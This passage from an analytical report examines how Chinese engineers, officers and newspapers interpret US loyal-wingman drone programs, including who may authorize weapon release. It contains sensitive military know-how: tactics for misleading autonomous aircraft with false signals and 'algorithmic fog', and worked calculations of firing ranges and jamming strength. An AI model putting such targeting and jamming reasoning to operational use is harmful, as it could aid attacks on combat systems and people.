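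Unlike the two first flights, an exercise at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida involved fighter pilots giving orders to drones. In *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*, Hodges reports that an F-16C pilot and an F-15E crew each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries in an air combat training scenario. The F-15E has two seats, so the exercise covered both a pilot working alone and a crew that could share the work. Hodges writes that the flight reduced the pilots' workload, but she gives no measurements and does not describe the orders they gave. She works for the laboratory that ran the test, which has an interest in its success.

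The Eglin flights came closest to the way of fighting that Chinese authors had described for years, although they used an older and cheaper aircraft than a CCA. In 2026 the Air Force moved on to weapons tests, starting with inert missiles, according to DefenseScoop. In July a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 at a digital target, Air Force Materiel Command announced.

### A survey from an air defense institute

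Chinese journals were slower than the newspapers to cover these tests. Zhao Qian, Zhao Wei and colleagues (2025) submitted a seven-page survey of American teaming projects in September 2024, and *Air & Space Defense* (空天防御) published it in March 2025, so they made their forecasts before either CCA had flown.

All five authors work at the Shanghai Electro-Mechanical Engineering Institute, which develops surface-to-air missiles. The institute and a university press publish the journal under the supervision of the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, the state group that builds most of China's space rockets.

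Zhao and colleagues write in their abstract that America's adversaries have steadily improved at "anti-access/area denial", an American term for using missiles, aircraft and other weapons to keep an enemy out of a region or limit what it can do there. As a result, they write, traditional American offensive weapons face several difficulties at once. They say the United States turned to crewed-uncrewed teaming in response, and hopes that artificial intelligence will help the aircraft manage complex missions and coordinate precisely.

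An air defense institute has a reason to favor this explanation, because it credits the kind of weapons the institute designs with changing American strategy. The explanation is still largely right. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) states that the purpose of flying CCA with crewed fighters is to improve operations in "contested airspace." American officials also cite their shrinking, aging fighter fleet as a cause, which would have been a problem even if Chinese defenses had not improved.

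The editors printed the survey in a group of articles on how drones cooperate and how to counter them. It follows three articles on intercepting one group of aircraft with another, recognizing drones by their radar echoes, and stopping swarms, so an air defense engineer reading the issue in order would have seen the American wingman as another target.

A CCA, however, differs from most of the other targets because it has a jet engine and no propeller. The article on radar echoes uses the micro-Doppler effect, the small frequency shifts that propeller blades add to an echo as they move toward the radar and then away from it. These shifts help to distinguish a drone from a bird. Radar can sometimes detect the spinning blades inside a jet engine, but designers of stealthy aircraft try to hide them.

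Zhao and colleagues predict that crewed-uncrewed teaming will develop in four ways:

| Prediction | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Stronger confrontation between whole systems (体系整体对抗更强) | Networks of sensors, commanders and weapons fight each other, and single aircraft matter less |
| A more resilient architecture (体系架构弹性更高) | The group keeps working after it loses some of its members |
| Cheaper combat capability (成本更低) | The force pays less for the same effect |
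| Faster generation of combat capability (生成更快) | The force can build up or replace its strength more quickly |

Each of these would make an air defense commander's work harder. Suppose a battery has 24 missiles ready and fires two at each target, so it can engage 12 targets before reloading. Four fighters alone would leave it with 16 missiles. If each fighter brings two wingmen, the battery faces 12 targets and uses all 24. If each wingman also releases one convincing decoy, there are 20 targets and the commander must choose among them. Destroying the aircraft with the radar would be the best choice if only one had a radar, but less useful if several did. The attacker can also replace cheap wingmen sooner than it can replace fighters and their pilots.

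The American tests since then support the prediction about speed, but the evidence on cost is more mixed. Chen reported that American officials expected the first CCA to cost between a quarter and a third as much as an F-35, or $20.5 million to $27.5 million. But Increment 2 designs were likely to do more and cost more. Zhao and colleagues could answer that they predicted the cost of a whole system's combat capability, and that an expensive wingman might still lower that cost, but this answer would make their forecast very hard to disprove.

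A central government ministry funded the survey through a project that the authors identify only by number.

### The missile academy's account of CCA

Guo Zhengyu and colleagues wrote about aircraft that already existed. Their ten-page article opens the second 2026 issue of *Aero Weaponry*, and its manuscript number dates from 2025. Guo and Liu Haoyu work at the China Airborne Missile Academy, AVIC's institute in Luoyang. Chen Zhiping serves in PLA Unit 94795 in Nantong, near Shanghai, and the other two authors are at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. The article might draw on knowledge of missiles, flight control and military practice, but the byline does not show what each author contributed.

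Guo and colleagues write in their abstract that CCA took more than ten years to go from a proposed concept to flying prototypes, and that development accelerated markedly in the last two years. In its announcements, however, the U.S. Air Force counts less than two years from the program's launch to the first flight. Chen quotes American media calling the speed unprecedented.

Both counts can be correct because they start at different points. Kendall introduced CCA under that name in 2022, so a history of more than ten years must include the earlier Loyal Wingman research and probably other programs. The longer count is more useful to a Chinese planner, because an official who heard only that the Americans took two years might expect a Chinese company to do the same without the decade of software and flight experiments that came first.

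The article covers the history of CCA, typical models, their flight performance and the key technologies for autonomous flight. It also analyzes their technical characteristics, American funding plans and the development roadmap. Guo and colleagues knew which aircraft the Air Force was testing, whereas in 2024 Yang and Zhang had to use the XQ-67A to represent General Atomics. Guo and colleagues still depended on what the Americans chose to disclose about performance. Funding plans also go out of date quickly, and if they did most of their work in 2025, they would have had to rely on budgets older than the Air Force's fiscal 2027 request.

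Guo and colleagues describe CCA in much the same way as the Congressional Research Service does in its briefing for American legislators. Both say that the Air Force "is developing a new type of" uncrewed system, mention the jet engines and then list similar missions. This suggests that Guo and colleagues used some edition of the briefing.

The Congressional Research Service describes CCA as "potentially equipped" for missions that include air-to-air combat, whereas Guo and colleagues write that the aircraft is equipped with air-to-air and air-to-ground missiles, sensors and jammers. Readers of the Chinese abstract could mistake a planned range of options for the standard equipment of every aircraft.

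Guo and colleagues also describe CCA as entering an intensive phase of flight tests while it is "being commissioned as equipment and forming combat capability". The part about flight tests was accurate. The Air Force had begun weapons integration testing by February 2026, but it did not award production contracts until June, and no unit could yet have taken a production aircraft to war. A statement about the next stage may have become one about the present in the English abstract.

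They emphasize air combat, which fits a missile academy's work, and expect uncrewed aircraft that can win air superiority to play an important role in future wars. Yang and Zhang's abstract, by contrast, lists reconnaissance, surface strike and electronic warfare.

Guo and colleagues list autonomous decision-making (自主决策) and autonomous control (自主控制) as separate keywords, a division like the one in Skyborg between the core and the aircraft's flight control computer. The first flights of 2025 mainly tested control and showed much less about how well the software makes decisions against an enemy trying to confuse it.

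### American reports in a Chinese design study

In *Operational Paradigm and Intelligent Decision-Making Architecture for Manned–Unmanned Cooperative Air Combat*, Lü Maolong, Ding Chenbo and three colleagues (2026) used American work for a different purpose, to set out how Chinese engineers should organize research on teaming. *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica* published the paper online on July 24, 2026. The five researchers come from the Air Force Engineering University, PLA Unit 93236, Beihang University and the Beijing Institute of Technology.

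Lü Maolong and colleagues write that nobody has systematically analyzed how crewed and uncrewed aircraft would work together in typical kinds of air combat, so engineers lack guidance on what to develop. They add that work on the separate technologies is fragmented because there is no common architecture for them.

The proposed architecture has three layers. In the first, analysts study a type of fight and derive the decisions that the team will need to make. In the second, engineers develop technology for those decisions, and in the third they test in simulation whether the parts work together. For example, if a wingman uses its radar while the fighter stays silent, the wingman must send the fighter each target's position and some measure of its certainty, and the pilot must be able to reply with a priority. The wingman's software must also decide when it has become too dangerous to keep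 tracking a target.

The paper ends with trial simulations of "micro-tasks", Lü Maolong and colleagues' term for small pieces of a battle. The simulations can show how to apply the architecture, but like Heron's 5-0 win, they are weak evidence of how a team would do in a full air battle.

Three of the 24 items in the reference list are American, all of them reports from the Mitchell Institute. Lee and Gunzinger wrote in 2022 about drones that strike inside defended territory. Gunzinger, Stutzriem and Sweetman argued for CCA in 2024. J. Michael Dahm's 2025 report, *Disconnected by Design*, is about advanced aircraft that cooperate while spread apart.

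Chinese journals normally number references in order of first citation. The first 17 items in this list include no American study, and most are Chinese research on teaming. The three Mitchell reports are numbers 19 to 21, between Zhang Lu's 2022 study of American teaming and Zhao Qian's survey. Lü Maolong and colleagues therefore probably used Chinese reviews to describe the field and the American reports for a single passage, perhaps the one on how such aircraft would fight.

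Wang Haifeng had relied much more on American documents in 2024. By 2026, an author could learn about the American programs from Chinese surveys and concentrate on a Chinese design. This saves work, but later papers can repeat a survey's mistake if their authors don't check the American original. The choice of reports also matters because the Mitchell Institute's writers are more likely than most American analysts to favor buying CCA in large numbers.

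Duan Haibin of Beihang, the last author on the paper, also wrote for a wider scientific readership in 2026. *2025年无人机热点回眸* (Duan, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a review of drone news from 2025, introduces drones as a driver of the "low-altitude economy", the Chinese government's term for businesses such as drone delivery and air taxis. It then covers new technology, trials, counter-drone tactics and regulation. The review presents autonomous cooperation chiefly as a source of economic growth, rather than as a way to win air battles, as the paper in the aeronautical journal does.

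### What newspapers told the public about the wingmen

In the headline of his article for Huanqiu, Chen asks whether the new drones can change the future of American air combat. He gives the companies' claims in full, including Anduril's statement that its software can identify targets and help direct a fight. He then presents doubts, mainly from American research institutes and an article in the Hong Kong outlet *Asia Times*.

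One of these doubts comes from an April 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments. According to Chen's summary, the Air Force designed CCA to be affordable and optimized it for quick strikes or long reconnaissance missions, so it does poorly at other tasks. Frequent flights would also create large fuel and maintenance problems. The CCA fleet does not exist yet, but by Chen's account of the report, the United States could lose 500 CCA within weeks in a major war unless it bought enough of them or developed a type more likely to survive.

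Chen also summarizes a June report from Harvard's Belfer Center (2025), whose author interned with US Navy test squadrons before he became an officer. By Chen's account, the report describes CCA's autonomy as immature and warns of delays, software errors and a lack of trust between people and machines. Chen's article ends with the report's conclusion that the Air Force should keep investing in crewed fighters, with CCA as a supplement.

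Elsewhere he relies on unnamed "analysis" that the stealth design of both prototypes is crude and that their internal weapons bays and range fall far short of what air combat requires. According to this analysis, they may be technology demonstrators that the Air Force will not buy in large numbers. Seven months later the Air Force gave both companies production contracts, so the aircraft were no longer just demonstrators. It has not disclosed how many it ordered, so the prediction may still prove partly right.

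The *Chongqing Morning Post* (2025), a city newspaper that compiled its report from other Chinese outlets, was more dismissive. It described the two aircraft as a product of American "technological anxiety" and cost compromises, and used an idiom about driving a duck onto a perch, which means pushing someone into a task they are not ready for. It also criticized features of the YFQ-44A that could make it easier to detect, such as the air intake under its body and the lack of an internal weapons bay.

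Some of the newspaper's figures cannot be right. It gave the YFQ-42A a length of 4.5 meters, a maximum takeoff weight of 1,200 kilograms and room inside for two AIM-120 missiles. One AIM-120 is about 3.7 meters long and weighs about 160 kilograms, so two would account for more than a quarter of the maximum takeoff weight. It also claimed that the aircraft could fly for 36 hours on 600 liters of fuel, or about 17 liters an hour, which is far too little for a jet of this kind.

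Its account of data links mixes a real problem with a mathematical mistake. The newspaper claimed that the data a group must send grows exponentially once it has more than ten CCA, and would soon exceed the capacity of an existing American link. Suppose every aircraft sends data to every other. A group of *n* aircraft then needs *n*(*n* − 1) one-way connections:

- 10 aircraft need 90.
- 20 aircraft need 380.

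Doubling the number of aircraft roughly quadruples the traffic. That growth is a serious problem, but it is far slower than exponential, and designers can reduce the load by having each aircraft send only what the others need.

The *Chongqing Morning Post* also cited a 2023 US Air Force questionnaire, without giving its title or sample size, in which only 42 percent of pilots said they would fully authorize AI to direct CCA in an attack. The newspaper listed this distrust among the obstacles to the American program.

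Chinese engineers also treat distrust of software as their own problem, although the public read about it as an American weakness. Xiong Wei, Zhang Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle collaborative interpretable method for intelligent air combat*, write that people find it hard to understand and trust the tactics that deep reinforcement learning produces. For example, a trained network may select a sharp left turn without any explanation that a pilot can check. Xiong and colleagues want methods that make such choices interpretable. Ding, who is listed second on the architecture paper, has also worked on teaming strategies that follow readable rules.

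### Cost and production trouble: the F-47

Chinese media have been harsher about the F-47, the crewed fighter that the Air Force intends to fly with CCA. In a study that CASI published on April 13, 2026, analysts at the research company BluePath Labs examined the early coverage. According to the summary in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What Are Chinese Media Outlets Saying About the F-47?*, the coverage focuses on high costs, troubles at the manufacturer Boeing, and American dependence on rare earth metals, most of which China produces.

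The commentator Zhang Xuefeng said that the F-47 would be the most expensive aircraft in history, and that its cost, combined with budget cuts, might keep the program from reaching its goals. Other outlets pointed to Boeing's late deliveries and its overspending on the KC-46 tanker. Jin Yinan saw the fighter as a reaction to China's progress. He believed the U.S. Air Force feared that competitors would overtake it, and compared this fear to the American shock when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.

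Dahm, the Mitchell Institute analyst whom Lü Maolong and colleagues cite, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Chinese state media write for three audiences. He said the outlets reassure the Chinese public that China can compete with the United States, suggest to China's neighbors that the United States will fail so that those governments think carefully about their alliances, and try to make officials in Washington doubt their own programs.

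His explanation fits the F-47 coverage well but is harder to apply to Chen's article on the wingmen. Chen wrote in Chinese and took his main criticisms from American institutes, so he told officials in Washington nothing new. His mostly Chinese readers learned that the Americans were moving fast and that some Americans expected disappointing results.

The American replies to the F-47 criticism also come from interested parties. General Dale White said that Boeing had succeeded in hiring staff for the project and that the fighter was on course to fly by 2028, three years after work began. The first production F-22 flew six years after the Air Force chose the design, but the F-47's 2028 flight is still only planned. John Venable, also of the Mitchell Institute, blamed most of Boeing's delays on supply problems since the pandemic and said that the F-47 needs only small amounts of rare earths.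 The institute and the magazine belong to the same association.

Chinese designers wrote about the same fighter in a much cooler tone. In *2025年美军下一代有人战斗机发展综述*, Wang Zixi and Yuan Cheng (2026) compare the F-47 with the F/A-XX, the carrier-based fighter the US Navy wants. Their review follows Guo and colleagues' article in *Aero Weaponry*. Wang works at AVIC's design institute in Chengdu, which paid for the research, and Yuan's affiliations include the missile academy in Luoyang.

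Wang and Yuan examine the official pictures of both fighters for what they show, what the Americans have deliberately obscured and what abilities they imply. They also compare the two programs' funding and progress, and conclude that the Air Force and the Navy have fundamentally different requirements. They acknowledge the problems that newspapers stress, identifying industrial capacity as one of the main factors, but they also discuss "potential advantages" in the new American ways of buying and managing aircraft. Engineers at a design institute have less use for reassurance than the general public does, because underestimating the F-47 might lead them to build the wrong fighter to counter it.

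### Chai Shan's account for PLA officers

In September 2025, the month of a Beijing parade that included new uncrewed combat aircraft, *PLA Daily* published an article by Chai Shan with a broad theory of how air warfare will change. The Washington Times (2026) called the article an internal report, although the newspaper is public. CASI translated it and described it as having "the imprimatur of orthodoxy".

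Chai's record gives some support to that description. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PLA Reconceptualizes Control of the Air* examines an article he wrote in 2022 for a special column in *PLA Daily*'s Military Forum section. Derek Solen, who wrote the study, considered the column an excellent guide to current ideas approved by the Central Military Commission. He found little new in Chai's article apart from a break with Giulio Douhet, the Italian general and early theorist of air power. A writer who repeats accepted ideas is a good source for them, but this is a signed article, and Chai's affiliation is unclear.

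In the 2025 article, Chai writes that air warfare will "ultimately and inevitably" become intelligentized. He expects uncrewed systems that adapt and coordinate on their own to take the lead, with AI managing their decisions. He also expects crewed aircraft to fight alongside drone formations that extend their sensors and add to their weapons, which is the main idea behind CCA. For now, he sees air forces moving toward distributed combat, in which stealthy aircraft spread out over a wide area and fire long-range missiles at targets beyond visual range.

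Chai goes further than the technical surveys in describing how to defeat an intelligentized opponent. He combines "hard kills", which destroy the enemy's most important smart weapons, with "soft kills" by deepfakes, computer viruses and what he calls "algorithmic fog". The aim is to confuse the enemy's picture of the battle so badly that its whole air system stops working properly. For example, false signals might cause a wingman to report fighters approaching from the north, and its pilot would turn the formation toward empty sky. The attacker would not need to shoot down the wingman, because its false reports would harm the enemy more than losing it would.

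Chai also writes that "decision-centric warfare", "mosaic warfare" and "algorithmic warfare" could soon appear on the battlefield. The Washington Times interprets this as describing what the PLA is developing. But mosaic warfare is DARPA's term, so Chai may have been describing American ideas that he expects the PLA to face.

In the passages the newspaper quotes, Chai focuses on the software and data links that the American aircraft depend on, and does not mention American budgets or late deliveries. The officers who read him would have to fight whatever aircraft the United States manages to build.

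## Who may order a weapon fired: Chinese readings of American practice, 2012 to 2026

Chai Shan proposes to defeat an intelligentized air force by confusing its software. A false report can do more harm if a wingman may fire because of it without waiting for a person to agree. Chinese analysts have been able to read everything American officials have said publicly on this point since 2012.

Chinese sources rarely comment directly on who may order a weapon fired in American practice. The abstracts of the two CCA studies from AVIC institutes, one by Yang and Zhang and the other by Guo and colleagues, do not mention it, although the full articles may. A long Chinese review of teaming, which covers the American Loyal Wingman program, does not discuss it. Chinese schemes for dividing work between pilots and drones are more useful, because they show what their authors would leave to software.

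### American statements, 2012 to 2026

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" since 2012. In its summary of the 2023 revision, the U.S. Department of Defense mentions those who authorize the use of a weapon, direct its use or operate it, all of whom must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, which govern when a force may shoot. In a war over the western Pacific, a general might authorize attacks on enemy fighters in a certain area, a fighter pilot might send a wingman against one formation, and an operator on the ground might transmit the command to fire. In each case, an official could truthfully say that a human decides.

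The Air Force's general policy is that people are responsible for lethal decisions, but it was more specific about Skyborg. According to DSIAC, a Pentagon technical information service, Skyborg would give pilots data to help them decide quickly, and the wingmen could fire at targets that the pilots designated. A pilot would therefore have to choose a particular target, which is a stricter requirement than being responsible for the result.

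Early in the CCA program, officers avoided making permanent promises. Major General R. Scott Jobe, director of plans and requirements at Air Combat Command, told reporters that the initial aircraft would not have "Terminator" autonomy, according to DefenseScoop's *'Live, live, die'*. He said the Air Force had aimed for "a base hit" and was still considering how pilots would oversee the aircraft. The headline suggests a pilot going through contacts on a screen and choosing which to attack. The War Zone's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say* reported that humans would stay heavily in the loop on lethal force "for the foreseeable future".

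After his X-62A flight in May 2024, Kendall said that people would always oversee the use of weapons. By July 2026, the Air Force was calling human oversight a "foundational principle" of CCA in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. The public commitment had become firmer, although officials can change a program's principles more easily than they can change a law.

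### How a Chinese analyst could read the American rule

Given these statements, a Chinese analyst could believe that the Americans sincerely intend people to keep the firing decision, that they are only waiting for better software, or that the rule exists mainly to satisfy lawyers and the public.

| Reading | American evidence for it | Closest Chinese evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere rule | The Air Force calls human oversight a "foundational principle" | No clear example |
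| Technical stopgap | Jobe spoke of the initial aircraft, and The War Zone of the "foreseeable future" | Newspaper articles from 2025 about distrust of the software |
| Legal or public-relations device | The directive leaves "appropriate" undefined | No clear example |
| Not discussed | | Lü Jinhu and colleagues' review, in full text |

The *Chongqing Morning Post* came closest to explaining why people keep the decision to fire when it listed American pilots' distrust of AI among the program's obstacles. On that view, people keep the decision because they do not yet trust the software, and they might give it up later. Chen's article for Huanqiu, which summarized an American report on immature autonomy, suggests the same explanation.

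The two articles only weakly support the "stopgap" reading. Both repeat doubts from American sources, and the Chongqing newspaper also printed impossible figures for the aircraft's size and fuel use. Neither is good evidence of what PLA officers think about American firing authority.

Engineers may say little about the subject because their journals deal with technology, and a rule about who may fire is a matter for commanders and lawyers. Chinese arms control specialists may have analyzed the directive in journals that aviation engineers seldom cite. Officers may also avoid assessing the American rule in detail because doing so would invite a comparison with the PLA's own, and the PLA keeps its operational regulations secret.

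### What Lü Jinhu and colleagues leave to the pilot

*Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle intelligent cooperation*, a review by Lü Jinhu and colleagues, never raises the question of who may order a weapon fired. The usual Chinese search term for "human in the loop", 人在回路, matches only part of 人在回路上 in the text, which means "human on the loop". The terms for weapons release (武器发射), authorization (授权) and the right to engage (交战权) do not appear.

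Lü Jinhu and colleagues organize their review around the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the American fighter pilot John Boyd devised to describe decisions in combat. Firing a missile would belong to the last step. The technology in the review that best fits that step is cooperative control, which covers flying in formation, avoiding collisions and tracking targets together. The review does not discuss how a drone gets permission to shoot.

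One of the schemes that they describe does cover an attack. It comes from the 2020 paper by Wang Xinyao and colleagues, who used the Pentagon's DoDAF diagrams to model crewed and uncrewed aircraft attacking targets in the air:

- A general command center draws up the battle plan.
- A ground station plans the drones' missions before they take off.
- The aircraft fly to the battle area, where the crewed aircraft takes control of the drones and they search and attack together.

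The crewed aircraft is clearly in charge during the attack. But "control" (控制) could mean that the pilot approves every missile launch, or that the pilot chooses an enemy formation and lets the drones divide the targets among themselves. Those arrangements would need different data links and training.

Lü Jinhu and colleagues also describe a 2013 design by Gangl, Lettl and Schulte, in which an assistant program in the fighter helps the pilot make decisions and a program in each drone carries out smaller tasks. According to the review, both the pilot and the assistant program can assign those tasks. If attacking a target counts as one of them, the assistant program could order the drone's program to fire. The review does not distinguish attack from other tasks, so it is unclear whether the design allows this.

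The review's most ambitious aim is for a drone to have equal standing (对等) with the crewed aircraft. A drone could have that standing without being allowed to decide when to shoot. Two human pilots may have equal skill, and one of them can still need the formation leader's clearance to attack. A designer could give a drone the judgment of a good human wingman and impose the same rule on it.

Lü Jinhu and colleagues give a practical reason for keeping the pilot involved. They write that drones interpret a scene precisely and consistently but understand it poorly, whereas people understand it well but tire, differ from one another and are less precise. For example, a drone might measure an aircraft's speed and height exactly but not recognize it as a damaged friendly fighter flying home by an odd route. Before a pilot and a drone can decide together, they need a picture of the battle that both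 can understand, and researchers have no complete theory of how to produce one.

They also review faster ways for a pilot to give orders, including speech, hand gestures and software that follows the pilot's gaze. Speech leaves the pilot's hands free for flying. Such methods could shorten the wait for the pilot's firing decision, which would reduce the pressure to delegate that decision to the drone.

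### The missile shot of July 2026

The Air Force announced on July 15, 2026 that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. Warner noted in *Stars and Stripes* that it did not reveal the date of the test. Before the test, engineers checked how the aircraft handled while carrying inert missiles, then tested in simulation whether it followed an operator's weapon commands exactly.

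The target was digital, so the missile had no real aircraft to hit. An Air Force spokesperson said the missile was inert (Stassis 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*), which normally means that it has a working motor but no explosive warhead. The test therefore shows that the aircraft can launch a missile safely on command, but it provides much less evidence about whether the aircraft could find and shoot down an enemy.

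Other countries had gone further in that respect. Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, writes that a Turkish Kizilelma drone fired two missiles in December 2025, one of them at a real target drone. Later that month an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat fired an AIM-120 that successfully engaged a jet-powered target.

The accounts differ on who gave the order:

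| Source | Who ordered the shot | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Air Force | "A human operator", in a general statement about CCA | Carried out the firing sequence within limits set by a pilot |
| Anduril | "An operator" | Took in a target track and fired as instructed |
| New Atlas | A human supervisor on the ground | Found the target, locked on and calculated a course |

Only New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* places the supervisor on the ground. That is plausible for an early test, but neither the Air Force nor Anduril confirmed it or named the operator. New Atlas also credits the aircraft with most of the work of locating the target. In Anduril's more modest account, which Trevithick quotes, the software "ingested" a track, which is a running estimate of a target's position and movement. Someone or something else may have supplied that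 track, since the target existed only in a computer and radar could not have detected it.

The directive has no general ban on autonomous weapon release, although New Atlas says the human order to fire follows from a standard American rule forbidding it. The CCA program's announcement is stricter than the directive. It states that the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human operator keeps control of the aircraft at all times.

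In the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees major weapons programs, said that CCA can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters." This need not contradict the promise, because a human operator can still make the decision to attack. The software can then check that the target is within range, pass its position to the missile and choose the moment of launch.

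But "parameters" could mean one target and a time limit, in which case the operator has made nearly the whole decision, or an area and a type of aircraft, in which case the software might choose among several targets that the operator has never seen. The promise that the operator always has control also doesn't account for a failed link, which would leave the operator unable to control the aircraft.

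The operator may end up far from any cockpit, perhaps at one of the portable command posts the Air Force tested in Ohio in August. A Chinese analyst who assumes the crewed fighter's pilot will order every shot could therefore misjudge whom to jam or attack.

In November a YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 over the Navy's China Lake range (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*). Stassis reported that its target was also digital.

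It is unclear how Chinese military media covered either shot. The main Chinese studies came too early to discuss them. Guo and colleagues published before July, and the architecture paper by Lü Maolong and colleagues appeared online nine days after the first announcement, which would have left almost no time for revision.

### Chinese and American uses of "on the loop"

CASI sorts Chinese thinking about the control of uncrewed aircraft into three levels:

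| Level | What the aircraft does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Acts on command | Commands the action |
| On the loop | Acts within preset instructions | Supervises, can intervene, and must still take part in a strike |
| Outside the loop | Acts on its own reading of the commander's intent | Sets the intent beforehand |

American readers can easily misunderstand the middle level, "on the loop." In American usage, a weapon with a human on the loop can usually pick and attack targets unless the supervisor stops it. In CASI's table, an aircraft at this level can fly, search and maneuver under supervision but needs a person before it can strike. A Chinese author who recommends moving to "on the loop" may therefore want the drone to have more freedom in everything except firing.

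The Air Force's description of CCA is close to this middle level. Software flies the aircraft and manages much of the mission, and a person decides whether to release a weapon. An American engineer discussing weapons, though, would call this arrangement "human in the loop."

The match is weaker in the details. The American directive allows an operator to select a group of targets and still classes the weapon as semi-autonomous. A rule requiring a person for a strike does not specify whether that person must approve each target or can approve the group. The two sides also differ on where the person sits. Chinese writings treat the crewed fighter as the command element, according to CNA's *The Race for Sixth Generation Fighter Supremacy* (2025), whereas the Air Force promises only that there will be an operator.

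CASI also describes the Chinese idea of "command by intervention". The commander sets the task, lets the aircraft carry it out and steps in when something needs to change. The US Navy has long applied a similar principle to people, called command by negation, in which a subordinate acts and the commander objects if necessary.

Command by intervention suits searching and flying, where a commander can usually correct a bad choice a few seconds later, but a launched missile is much harder to call back. If the PLA applied command by intervention to weapons, a drone would fire unless a person objected, which would conflict with the middle level of CASI's table. Using it only for the rest of the mission would fit both the table and the American description of CCA. The phrase alone does not show that Chinese authors want drones to fire without approval.

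### What a 20-second wait costs

A hypothetical example, which comes from none of the Chinese papers, shows why the choice becomes harder when an enemy can jam the link. A wingman flies 40 kilometers ahead of a crewed fighter while a hostile aircraft approaches it head-on. Each flies at 270 meters per second, about nine-tenths of the speed of sound at high altitude, so they close at 540 meters per second. If the wingman waits 20 seconds for permission to fire, the distance between them shrinks by:

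540 × 20 = 10,800 meters, or about 11 kilometers

Suppose the wingman could fire at 60 kilometers and the enemy at 55. The gap closes from 60 to 55 kilometers in a little over nine seconds, so a 20-second wait gives the enemy the first shot. In the table, "on the loop" has its American meaning, and the supervisor gets five seconds to object:

| Control over firing | Link works and the person agrees | Link jammed |
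|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Fires at 49.2 km | Holds fire |
| On the loop | Fires at 57.3 km | Holds fire if the rule treats silence as refusal, fires at 57.3 km if it treats silence as consent |
| Outside the loop | Fires at 60 km | Fires at 60 km |

An aircraft at the middle level of CASI's table would behave like the one in the top row, because both need a person for a strike.

In-the-loop control loses the wingman about 11 kilometers when the link is working. If the link is jammed, the wingman cannot shoot at all and has about nine seconds to turn away before the enemy can fire. An author who expects jamming throughout a war could conclude that such a wingman would be useless as a fighter just when its side needed it. Lü Jinhu and colleagues do not discuss weapons in these terms, but they ask how a team can finish its mission without communications and doubt that central human command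 can cope with fast combat. Both concerns are reasons to give the drone more freedom.

Chinese concepts that keep the crewed fighter outside enemy range make this problem worse. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance. If the fighter and an enemy jammer have equal transmitters and antennas, and the jammer is 60 kilometers from the wingman, the fighter's signal at 40 kilometers reaches the wingman 2.25 times as strong as the jamming:

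(60 / 40)² = 2.25

If the fighter stays 80 kilometers back, its signal falls to about 0.56 times the strength of the jamming. Directional antennas and better coding can help, but keeping the pilot at a safer distance still makes it harder for the pilot to order the shot.

Instead of delegating the decision to fire, the pilot could have the wingman request permission as soon as it detects the enemy. If that happens at 75 kilometers, a 20-second wait ends at about 64 kilometers, before the wingman is in range to fire. The wait then does not shorten the distance from which the wingman can fire, and the wingman sends its request while the jammer is farther away. This works only if the wingman can detect and identify the enemy early enough, which is difficult against a stealthy aircraft.

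The pilot could also approve an attack in advance, for instance on any of four enemy fighters in a certain area during the next five minutes. If the link then failed, the wingman could still fire under that approval. This resembles White's "pilot-defined parameters." But a friendly fighter at 270 meters per second covers 81 kilometers in five minutes, so it could be well outside the area when the pilot gives the approval and inside it when the wingman fires.

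This danger is also a reason not to delegate fully. Jamming that cuts off the pilot's orders may also cut off updates on where friendly aircraft are, so the wingman would begin making its own decisions when it had the least information. An enemy who knew this could jam the link and then present decoys. The YFQ-44A currently carries weapons on two external mounts, so with one missile on each, a single shot at a decoy would waste half its armament. Before a war or in its first hours, an unidentified contact might also be an airliner.

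Cost further weakens the case for delegation. Kendall estimated that about three CCA cost as much as one F-35. If delegation saved fewer than three wingmen for each friendly F-35 shot down by mistake, it would lose money even without counting the pilot. A supporter of delegation could answer that a wingman forbidden to fire leaves the crewed fighter behind it exposed, so waiting can also get a pilot killed. Which risk is greater depends on how often the software misidentifies aircraft in real combat, which tests against digital targets cannot measure.

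### China's position at the United Nations

In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks in Geneva, China divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable kinds. It gave the unacceptable kind five features: the power to kill, no human control throughout the task, no way to stop the weapon once it starts, indiscriminate effects, and the ability to learn beyond what people expect. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous if they stay under human control and people can suspend them at any time. The American directive instead sets a procedure for approving autonomous weapons. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic and Human Rights Watch, lists both countries among those that have resisted a binding treaty at talks held since 2014, though China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons.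 A jammed wingman that attacks targets its pilot approved earlier would fit neither Chinese category well. Nobody could suspend it during the jamming, so it would not qualify as acceptable, but it would lack several features of the unacceptable kind because a person chose its targets and it need not kill indiscriminately or learn in flight.

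## Chinese aircraft and exercises compared with the recommendations

Since 2021, Chinese companies and the PLA have shown several jets that could serve as loyal wingmen, and PLA media have reported exercises that combine drones with fighters. These can be roughly compared with what Chinese authors recommended, such as Wang Haifeng's call for high-performance drones. The comparison is rough partly because designers almost certainly began work on the jets in the September 2025 parade before Wang published his article in 2024. Where an aircraft matches the article, he may have been describing a project already under way.

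A Chinese aircraft's resemblance to an American one is also hard to interpret, because stealth limits the choice of shapes. An air intake on top of the body, for example, hides the engine from radars below. Two teams can therefore arrive at similar designs independently, though a close match in many details makes copying more likely.

### The FH-97 and FH-97A

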